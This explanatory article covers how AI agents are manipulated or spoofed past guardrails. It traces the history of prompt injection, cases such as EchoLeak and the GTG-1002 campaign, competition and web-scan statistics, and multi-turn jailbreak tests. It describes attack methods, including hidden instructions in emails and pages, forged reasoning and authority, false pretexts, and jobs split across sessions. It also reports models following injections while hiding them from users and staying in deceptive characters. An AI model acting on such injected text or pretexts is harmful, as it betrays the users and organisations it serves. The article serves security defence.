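# Guardrail bypass by spoofed and manipulated AI agents, and what it changes for security teams

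## What AI agents and their guardrails are

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can search a company's files, change a customer's record, run code, send an email or pay a supplier, without anyone setting the order of steps in advance. Companies want agents because of this freedom, but it also makes agents worth attacking. If an agent reads email from strangers and has access to the accounts system, a stranger may be able to use that access through the agent without stealing any login details.

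A guardrail is any safeguard that should stop an agent from doing harm. Guardrails include refusals that a developer trains into the model, written instructions, filters, permission rules and the person who has to approve a payment. Attackers get around them either by manipulating a genuine agent until it works against its own user or owner, or by posing as an agent that somebody already trusts.

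### One task, step by step

OpenAI's guide for security executives, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that interprets its input. The agent is allowed to inspect a private code repository, run approved tests and open a draft pull request (a proposed change for a person to review), but not to put code into production.

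The request goes first to the harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text and images the model receives at a given step, whoever wrote them. Here that would include the operator's standing instructions, the developer's request, a description of every available tool and perhaps some notes from an earlier session. The model processes the context and produces more text, which may include a tool call, a request in a fixed format to do something such as open a particular file. The harness carries out the call, using whatever credentials the repository requires, and adds the file's contents to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context. This time it might call for a test run, and the harness adds those results to the context too. This cycle repeats until the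 model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost.

The model doesn't touch the repository directly. It writes requests that ordinary software carries out, and every enforceable safeguard depends on that software being able to refuse them. The results of those requests create a risk, because a file that an outsider edited last week enters the same context as the developer's instructions. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that tool results usually return without any explicit mark of how far to trust them. Where a harness does add labels, the model still has to interpret them as text.

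### Who controls the parts

The provider usually trains the model and runs it on request. The harness may run on the company's machines, the provider's, or both. When the company operates the agent, OpenAI holds the company responsible for the running environment, credentials and access controls. When a provider operates the platform, it takes on much of the work of securing the service and isolating customers from one another. The company still decides who may start the agent, what data it may reach and when someone must approve an action. The company also remains responsible for any connector it runs inside its own network, even if a remote agent sends the request.

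Tools are the functions that the harness can run for the model, such as a browser, a database query or a payment interface. The company, a vendor or a stranger may have written them. Many harnesses reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and use outside tools and data.

Memory is information that carries over from one step or session to another. Chu divides it into the current context, a store that lasts for one session, a long-term store and learned patterns of tool use. Whoever runs a store nominally controls it, but much of its content comes from what the agent has read, so an outsider's text can end up there. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that make other systems accept the agent's requests. OpenAI advises companies to issue short-lived credentials limited to a single task, and to keep them out of the context, where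 the model could repeat them.

No single party controls everything in an agent's context. In principle, the sources of that text are ranked in what Chu calls the principal hierarchy. The developer comes first, then the operator who deploys the agent, then the user, and last the environment, meaning everything the agent happens to read. When instructions conflict, the agent should follow the higher-ranking source. Chu argues that most agents in effect treat text from the environment as highly trusted. This failure had been known for years, and Chu blames it for every attack on tool use in a survey of 116 papers. One person classified all the papers and no second reader checked the results, so the claim that it explains every attack deserves some caution.

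### How the flaw got its name

Prompt injection first appeared in simple programs that added a few lines of instructions to a user's text and sent both to a model. On 3 May 2022 Preamble, an AI safety company in Pittsburgh, privately reported to OpenAI that a user's text could override the instructions given to GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, which the company published on 22 September 2022.

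By then the attack was already public. On 11 September Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a passage, followed an order inside the passage instead. The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2022), proposed the name. He took it from SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form and poorly written software runs them as part of its own query. Willison usually gets the credit for the phrase, but he gives it to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who used it on 13 May 2022. Preamble has a commercial interest in being recognized as the first to discover the attack, since it filed for patents on remedies, according to its *5 Years of Defending AI*. However, *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), an article for the security firm NCC Group, also credits the May report to Preamble's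 co-founder Jon Cefalu.

The comparison with SQL injection is helpful up to a point. Programmers largely stopped that attack by sending the query and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, and Preamble designed a scheme that marked each token (a fragment of text, the unit a model processes) as trusted or untrusted. But one variant of GPT-3 already accepted the instruction and the input as separate parameters, and injection still worked on it. Four days after proposing the name, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" the attack. In April 2023 he added a note to his first post saying that a clean separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

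*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker doesn't have to be the person typing the prompts, as the earlier work had assumed. The researchers planted instructions in material that a model was likely to retrieve, and the model followed them while working for someone else. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, could read the page open in a user's browser, and instructions on that page affected it even when the user couldn't see them. The instructions could also arrive in an email or in text that the user copied from a website. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, and warned that attacks would become more serious as models gained autonomy. Their demonstrations were qualitative, and only later studies measured success rates.

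### Who attacks, and who gets hurt

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer forbids. The attacker is the user, and the attack harms the developer, who loses control of the product, and anyone the user then uses the output against.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is again the person typing, but the target is an application that someone else has built on the model. The attacker's text enters the same prompt as the application's instructions, and the model follows it instead of them. In September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Strangers soon made it post whatever they liked, and one got it to reveal its instructions.

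In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. This harms the user or the user's employer, even though the user did nothing wrong and may have asked only for a summary.

People use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" loosely, as Willison (2024) complained. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted text, a test that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces. Greshake and colleagues also count a user's evasion of content restrictions as prompt injection.

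The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters in practice. Someone attempting a jailbreak typically wants something that the developer forbids to everyone, so the model can refuse based on the content of the request. An injected instruction may be to forward a document, which is the sort of task the agent is there to do. The only problem is where the request came from, which is what a model has the most difficulty determining from the text it receives.

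### Two kinds of guardrail

The most useful question a security team can ask about a guardrail is whether it still works after an attacker has fooled the model.

Trained refusals, written instructions and model-based filters all depend on a model's judgement. A developer trains the model to decline certain requests. An operator writes into the context that the agent must ignore commands it finds in files. A second model examines incoming text or a proposed action and flags what looks wrong. The strength of these guardrails is that a model can interpret what a request means. It can tell a request to explain a phishing email from a request to write one, and can decline a harmful plan that no rule-writer foresaw.

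The drawback is that any text the model processes can sway its judgement, including the attacker's, and the operator's warning is only more text. One of Goodside's examples already contained a long warning that the passage might include tricks, and the trick still worked on GPT-3. Filters share this weakness because a model decides what to flag, even though the harness can block whatever is flagged. Willison passed on an example from Marco Buono in which the injected text carried a second message, addressed to the detector, and the detector reported that nothing had happened. GPT-3 is now outdated, so the question is how often such attacks work on newer models, and even a low rate is not a guarantee.

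Permissions, network rules and approval take effect outside the model. For example, the agent's account can lack permission to merge code, the machine that runs the agent can be limited to listed addresses, and the harness can hold a payment until a person confirms it. In OpenAI's coding case, a file in the repository contains an instruction to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. Repository policies block both changes, regardless of how the model interprets the file. The agent may still waste time or propose a harmful fix, but the damage does not reach production.

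Such rules can't judge purpose. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and amount may be within the rules, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. A rule applied at one point also can't undo what happened earlier. If an agent reads confidential customer records to draft a reply, a reviewer who blocks the reply can't undo that access, and the data may still leave by another permitted path. Isolation has to come from the environment in which the harness runs, not from the harness itself.

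Human approval has features of both kinds. The harness enforces the pause, but the quality of the decision depends on what the reviewer sees. OpenAI therefore wants reviewers to see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service.

OpenAI's guide concludes that advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not occur automatically. The guide reports no tests, and OpenAI sells agents, so only the reasoning supports this conclusion. The reasoning is good, because persuasive text in an agent's context can't change which addresses a list permits, provided the agent has no way to edit the list.

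Adding guardrails doesn't necessarily add protection. Chu divides an agent system into seven layers, including the model, its memory, its tools and its interactions with other agents, and gives a short proof that a defence that reads data from only one layer doesn't change the probability of detecting an attack whose payload is only in another. The result nearly restates its assumptions, since a check can't react to data it never receives. Real attacks also often cross several layers, which gives a defence more than one chance to detect them. The result is still a useful reminder to find out what a filter reads before counting it as protection.

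### Manipulated agents and spoofed agents

A manipulated agent is a genuine agent that an attacker has steered into acting against its user or owner. The coding agent becomes one if it follows the instruction in that file and tries to switch off the security test. Its identity is still genuine, with its own account, a valid token and a real developer who started the task.

A spoofed agent is a program or message that falsely claims to be, or to come from, a trusted agent. It does not have to contain a language model. For example, a scraper might identify itself to an online shop as a well-known company's shopping assistant, or a payments agent might receive a message that bears the procurement agent's name but comes from another source.

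Spoofed and manipulated agents require different checks. Proof of identity, such as a cryptographic signature, exposes a spoofed agent but not a manipulated one, which can still sign. Tight permissions limit what a manipulated agent can do, but they don't help a shop decide which agents to admit. An attacker can also combine spoofing and manipulation, because a message forged to look like it came from a trusted colleague is a promising way to manipulate a genuine agent.

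### Where an attacker can get in

Chu lists the parties who might betray an agent, and OpenAI lists the classes of attack to test for. Grouping the items in both lists by where the attacker gets in gives six points of entry. Chu's scheme has no separate layer for credentials, but OpenAI treats the abuse of identity and delegated authority as a separate class.

| Point of entry | Who can reach it | What an attacker can do there | Route |
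|---|---|---|---|
| Content the agent reads | Anyone who can publish a page, send an email or edit a shared file | Plant instructions that the agent follows | Manipulated agent |
| User requests | The user, or someone who has taken over the user's account | Jailbreak the model or override the application's instructions | Manipulated agent |
| Other agents | Any program that can send the agent a message | Claim a trusted agent's name, or pass instructions through a genuine agent that the attacker already steers | Spoofed or manipulated agent |
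| Tools | The tool's author, and whoever updates it later | Hide instructions in a tool's description or results, or change what the tool does | Manipulated agent |
| Memory | Anyone whose text the agent stores | Leave instructions or false facts that take effect in a later session | Manipulated agent |
| Credentials | Anyone who steals a token, or who steers an agent that holds one | Act with stolen or excessive authority | Spoofed agent if the attacker uses the token directly, manipulated agent if the real agent does |

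## Instructions hidden in the material an agent reads

Anyone who can publish a web page or send an email can put text in front of an AI agent, which makes content the most exposed of the six points of entry. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) gives an example from a public competition in attacking agents. A user asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages. One email looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark another email as read and leave it out of the summary. That other email is about a contract deadline the user must not miss. The assistant follows the instruction and gives the user a tidy summary that omits the deadline.

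### How the attack works

The attacker first chooses a place that the agent is likely to read and outsiders can write to. For an email assistant, that's the inbox. For a coding agent, it might be a code comment or a pull request description, and for an agent that operates a browser, it might be an advertisement. The instructions don't have to be visible to people. A web page can hide them in comments that browsers never display or in white text on a white background, and software that extracts the page's contents may pick up both.

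The agent then fetches the attacker's message itself when it lists the inbox, and the message enters its context along with the other emails. Nobody has broken into anything at this point. Gavish (2026) points out in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the attack may not even need a request from the user. An agent that sorts every email on arrival would read the message without one.

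The attack then succeeds or fails when the model produces its next step. Developers train models to follow instructions, and the attacker's instruction is now in the same context as the user's. Small models have little resistance to these attacks. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small open models on simulated banking tasks with four types of injection. The attacks took over between 82% and 100% of the runs, depending on the model. For one model, Qwen-2.5-14B, the researchers also searched the written reasoning for words of objection. They found them in only about 6% of the successful attacks, where the model objected and then carried out the instruction anyway. Large commercial models resist far better, as the competition results show.

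Some injections don't look much like orders. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) gave five models industrial paperwork such as safety data sheets. Some injections told the model to abandon its instructions, while others told it to replace a correct fact with a false one. GPT-4o abandoned its instructions in 30% of the trials but accepted the false correction every time. A Claude Sonnet model never abandoned its instructions but accepted 45% of the false corrections. The difference makes sense because correcting figures is a normal part of working with such documents. The researchers used made-up documents and put half of the injections straight into the prompt, so the rates may not carry over to real paperwork.

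If the model follows the injection, the harness carries out the action with the credentials it already has. The competition's organisers kept the harmful action close to the agent's real task. For example, an email assistant must be able to mark emails as read, so a simple permission rule would also let it mark the one the injection targets.

The user sees only the agent's final answer, and the injection can also include instructions for writing that answer. Most products keep a record of the tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that these records are too long and complicated for people to check in practice. A user who gets a plausible summary also has little reason to check them.

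### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Parameterised queries largely ended SQL injection by separating the query from the data. For a login form, the developer writes the query in advance with a placeholder for the username, and the database treats whatever the visitor types only as a value for that placeholder. If someone types a database command into the form, the database searches for a user with that text as their username instead of running the command.

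David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that it's dangerous to expect a cure for language models like the one for SQL injection. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no separate stage for fixing the instructions before it takes in the data. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a line telling the system to approve it for interview. That line and the recruiter's request are both part of the text the model uses to predict its answer.

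Developers can mark the CV as untrusted, train the model to prioritise the recruiter's instructions, or scan for injections. David C sees all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't inherently make one. He accepts that some make attacks harder, but thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries can stop SQL injection.

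He is right to hedge. Training teaches models to give some text more weight than other text, and the competition results show that some models have learned this much better than others. But unlike a parameterised query, which works no matter what the attacker types, this learned tendency depends on the wording, which the attacker chooses.

Even a perfect separation between instructions and data would not protect an agent from false data. An attacker could put a false claim in a document without including any instruction, and an agent that trusts the document would still be misled. Similarly, a database that uses parameterised queries will still store a false invoice amount.

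David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, an old term for a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". If an agent calls tools, he says, the potential damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. If a business can't tolerate the risk that remains after it has limited the damage, the job may not suit a language model. Google sells an assistant that reads people's email, and Gavish, who works on AI security there, also writes that a team can't solve indirect injection and move on.

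David C also worries that companies are repeating the mistake that led to SQL injection attacks, by building language models into most of their applications before securing them. By his account, those attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites but most of the sites had not yet protected themselves. It took a decade of break-ins and leaks to bring about better defaults.

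### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents, had a serious flaw of this type until 2025, known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). In its own record of the flaw, which Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces, Microsoft says only that an unauthorised attacker could disclose information over a network.

Positive Technologies' vulnerability database entry *Microsoft · M365 Copilot · CVE-2025-32711* describes the attack. The attacker sends an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a routine question, Copilot retrieves the email as background, and the model follows the instructions and gathers internal data, which could come from the company's file storage or Teams chats. The data then goes to the attacker's server inside a link.

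Positive Technologies calls this a "zero-click" attack that needs no user interaction, which is true in that the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. But the email has no effect until the employee asks Copilot a question that brings it into the context.

The leak depended on four failures. Copilot put a stranger's email into the same context as the company's own information, and the model treated part of the email as an instruction. Copilot could also gather data unrelated to the employee's question, and the attacker could get around a browser rule that limits which outside addresses a page may contact. A second entry, Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025), attributes the leak to a lack of isolation between trust boundaries, the points in a system where data or requests pass between parties that deserve different degrees of trust.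 Of the four failures, only following the email's instruction was an error of judgement by the model. Blocking the outgoing connection would have kept the data inside the company even after the model followed that instruction.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while Intruder's *CVE 2025 32711* lists a score of 7.5. Microsoft's score is higher because it includes effects on systems beyond Copilot and some tampering with data, both of which the lower score leaves out. Microsoft released a fix in May 2025 and published the record on 11 June. According to RedGem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, a repost of a news report, customers had nothing to install and there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. Customers also couldn't have repaired the flaw themselves, because Microsoft runs Copilot as an online service.

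### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

EchoLeak is evidence that an attack could get through a major product, but it doesn't show how often attacks work. Dziemian and colleagues tried to measure that with the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the competition that included the email assistant. The security company Gray Swan AI hosted it with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

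The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools such as email or shopping services, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario was a half-finished conversation with one slot for the attacker's text. Participants could read the conversation and knew which action they had to make the agent take. The model then got one turn, in which it could make several tool calls.

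An attack usually had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then graded the agent's final answer, mainly on whether it gave the user any sign that something was wrong. Earlier tests of agents had left out this second check, called the concealment requirement. Seven scenarios used only the program, so concealment didn't count in them, and two used only the grader.

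The attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeeded, ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in each of the 37 scenarios counted in the final results (the other four came from a trial round), and Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of them.

Participants could try an attack, look at the response and submit it for judging only if they liked what they saw. Almost 13% of the roughly 68,000 submitted attempts succeeded, compared with about 3% of all attempts. The success rates also depend on the concealment requirement. The more robust models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, but their final answers met that requirement in only about a quarter to a half of those cases. If a company runs an agent overnight with nobody reading its answers, the 1% to 3% rate is the more relevant one.

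Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that used tools, 3.1% against computer-use agents and 2.5% against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have been harder to attack because they came from real transcripts, which probably look more like developers' safety training data. If so, the gap reflects how the organisers built the test, and coding agents may not be safer in general. The order also varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable in computer use, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded. Opus 4.5 was also more vulnerable in computer use than with tools, though its computer-use rate was only 1.1%.

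More capable models weren't reliably safer. The researchers compared attack success rates with scores on a difficult science test and found only a weak link, which could easily have been due to chance. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more than capability.

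The researchers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. But the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. An attacker who beats the strongest model therefore has a text that will probably work on many others, which weakens the case for using several models as protection.

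The researchers sorted the attacks into 27 strategies. The most successful was forged reasoning, in which the injected text imitates the model's own thoughts. It worked 4.3% of the time, compared with 4.1% for telling the model to stop thinking critically and 4.0% for coercion through promised rewards or threatened punishments. These differences are small, and a few prolific participants could have caused them by reusing a favourite strategy. Forged authority worked across the widest range of scenarios and models. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that claimed special control over the model, and between them they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

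Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn. An ordinary attacker would probably succeed less often, because real attackers usually can't see the conversation or the name of the tool call they need, and the organisers had asked for any extra filters to be off. A determined attacker could do better, since the competition lasted about three weeks and didn't allow attacks that build up over several turns. The researchers also warn that participants spread their effort unevenly and that nobody could test each attack more than once per model.

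Some of those involved had a stake in the results. Gray Swan sells this kind of testing. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, and Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition. But participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so they couldn't easily have favoured one.

### What has changed since

The Arena tested models from 2025, and newer models resist its attacks better. When the researchers reran the attacks and added Gemini 3 Pro, 16% succeeded against it, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026), citing Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, reports that by autumn 2026 less than 1% of the attacks carried over from the Arena succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

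The Arena has become a regular part of testing before release. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists it among the outside evaluations of Beam, the company's first open-weight model. The carried-over attacks are old, however, and Gray Swan gave each participating developer the ones that had worked on that developer's models. A low success rate for these attacks could therefore mean that a model has become better at ignoring injections in general, or only these ones.

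Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models against a swarm of AI agents that shared notes and kept revising their attacks. The swarm could still get every model to take actions the user hadn't asked for.

### How a low rate adds up

Even if an attack succeeds only 0.5% of the time, repeated attempts can make at least one success likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.5% and n = 200, that's 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.

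| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5 in the Arena) | 5% | 22% | 63% | 99% |
| 1.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 10% | 39% | 87% | over 99% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

If a model is five times as hard to fool, an attacker needs five times as many attempts to reach the same odds of success. The improvement delays a successful attack but doesn't rule one out.

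Real attempts aren't independent, though, mainly because some texts work and most don't. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, even though a new attempt on a Claude model succeeded only about 1% of the time or less. Suppose that one text in a hundred works half the time and the other 99 never work, so the average success rate is 0.5%. An attacker who sends 200 different texts has a 63% chance of at least one success, but an attacker who picks one text and sends it 200 times has only about a 1% chance.

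The same effect applies across companies. If a thousand companies use the same model in similar products and an attacker sends them all the same text, the outcomes are correlated, so the attack may well fail at almost all of them or work at a great many at once.

Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their odds of success. In the competition, successes against several models began to rise faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had started reusing a strategy that worked. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need to refine an attack and may leave traces while doing so. A company that notices the tenth attempt and blocks the sender may prevent the other 190.

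The risk also depends on the task. Every attack on Opus 4.5 failed in 24 of the 37 scenarios, so the successes behind its 0.5% average all came from the other 13. A security team can't tell from the average which group its own agent's task resembles.

Across the whole competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. The formula is therefore a reasonable first estimate for a crowd of people trying many different attacks, but a poor guide to what one attacker with one text will achieve.

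### Injections on the live web

The n in the formula is the number of attacks an agent meets, and most of the pages and emails it reads won't contain one. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) tried to count the attacks on the public web. They searched about half of an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. Then they reviewed the matches, some of them in groups, to remove tutorials and articles that only discuss prompt injection.

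They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one page in 124,000. Results from two search services for internet-connected machines brought the total to almost 15,400.

Only 13 of the injections in the whole collection are attempts to steal data. Site operators had put about 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. The largest group in the collection, about 8,900 injections, is meant to spoil an AI system's output, for instance by asking for random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues count this group as offensive, although a site owner who objects to scraping might call it self-defence. Roughly 4,100 are instructions not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, another 3,100 are meant to make a bot reveal itself, and about 1,500 are meant to promote a product, a source or a job candidate.

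Just 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. About half of the injections are in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page but browsers don't display. If a harness passes only the page's text to the model, the model never receives the injections in the headers.

Khodayari and colleagues tested the injections in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models followed up to 8% of the injections when they received the page as plain text. When the format kept more of the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. This is useful to anyone who builds a harness, but summarising is a mild test because an agent with more tools has more ways to do damage.

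Google reached a similar view from its own scan of Common Crawl, published on 23 April 2026, according to Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse*. Google's researchers searched for known phrases, had Gemini sort the results and checked them by hand. They found pranks, attempts to influence search results and instructions meant to keep AI agents away, along with a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete a user's files. Most seemed to come from individuals experimenting or joking, and the researchers saw few of the advanced techniques that security experts had published. However, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives only the relative increase, and growth from a small base may not mean much yet.

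Both scans relied on known phrases, so they would have missed attacks worded differently, and David C points out that an attack can be reworded in endless ways. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and contains no private inboxes or shared files. An attacker who wants one particular company's data has little reason to put the instructions on a public page. EchoLeak, for example, needed only one email, which neither scan could have found.

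## False pretexts that talk an agent past its refusals

Sometimes the attacker is the agent's own user, who can type a request directly instead of planting instructions in an email or a web page. The model will usually refuse an openly harmful request, so the attacker tries to make it look acceptable.

### How a refusal goes wrong

A developer can't train a model to refuse everything that might contribute to harm. A network scan is the first step in many break-ins and in many paid security tests. The model has to judge what the scan is for, and most of its evidence comes from the person asking.

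That person can lie about who they are or what they have permission to do, and a model can't check those claims from the text alone. In November 2025 Google reported that attackers were posing as security researchers and students to get help from its Gemini models. One attacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already compromised, and Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which people break into practice systems, and Gemini helped. According to Google, the attacker kept using the same story for several weeks.

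An attacker can also split a harmful job into steps that look harmless. Building a login page and writing a script that forwards form entries are both ordinary web development, but together they can make a phishing site. If the attacker asks for each piece in a new session, the model doesn't have the earlier requests in its context.

An attacker can also escalate gradually over a long conversation, starting with an innocent question and making each request only slightly worse than the one the model has just answered. With its earlier answers now in the context, the model may agree to something it would have refused at the start.

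Training against single harmful prompts doesn't necessarily prevent this. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a small Llama model with "circuit breakers", a type of training meant to interrupt harmful answers. Earlier research had found that circuit breakers cut the success rate of various single-prompt attacks to 3.8% on average. The hardened model did only slightly better than the original against conversations that escalated gradually. The test covered ten forbidden goals, and both models refused all of them when asked directly.

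### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025).

The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. They also built software that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The software kept track of the whole attack, so an instance could do its part without any information about the wider purpose.

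The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in, using stolen credentials and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude also made mistakes, reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

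The false pretext worked long enough for the campaign to start. Anthropic says that the attack's persistence eventually triggered detection, but does not identify the signal. At its peak, the activity involved thousands of requests, at several operations per second. In the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

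Outsiders can check very little of this account, though Google's cases make the pretext easy to believe. Anthropic didn't name the victims, publish the prompts, or give technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other defenders could search for in their records. It also published no evidence for blaming a Chinese group. Anthropic estimated the 80% to 90% share of tactical work from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but it didn't show the calculation or define what counts as tactical. Protecting victims is a good reason to withhold their names, but it doesn't explain all of these omissions.

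### Jobs split across sessions

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an Iranian attacker who built malware and phishing pages to spy on people in Iran. The attacker used free Claude accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single operator. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the attacker split the job into ordinary-looking web development requests and spread them across later, smaller sessions. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for the split requests.

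Sometimes even a complete conversation doesn't reveal the operator's purpose. A China-based studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 characters on dating apps that claimed to offer only human company. At least 25,000 people talked to these characters over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and nothing in the conversations revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the conversations Anthropic sampled, including a few in which it identified the harm in its reasoning.

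Anthropic published domains and network addresses for several of the 2026 cases, which gives other companies more to search for than the GTG-1002 report did. But only Anthropic has the conversations, and The National (2026) quotes a user on X who complained that the company was again making claims "that cannot be verified".

### Cisco's multi-turn tests

Cisco, which sells AI security products, has tried to measure how much attackers gain by spreading an attack over several exchanges. Its first test, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, covered eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that these multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, with the highest success rate, 92.78%, against Mistral Large-2.

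In a follow-up, *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models, which customers can use only as a service. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could respond to the model's replies by rewording a refused request, splitting up the task, adopting a persona or escalating gradually. An attack succeeded if the attacker reached the goal. The table shows some of the results.

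| Model | Success rate of single prompts | Success rate of multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5, even though GPT-5.4 was almost as robust in single-prompt tests, so single-prompt results alone could mislead a buyer. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks, so a company should test the configuration it plans to use.

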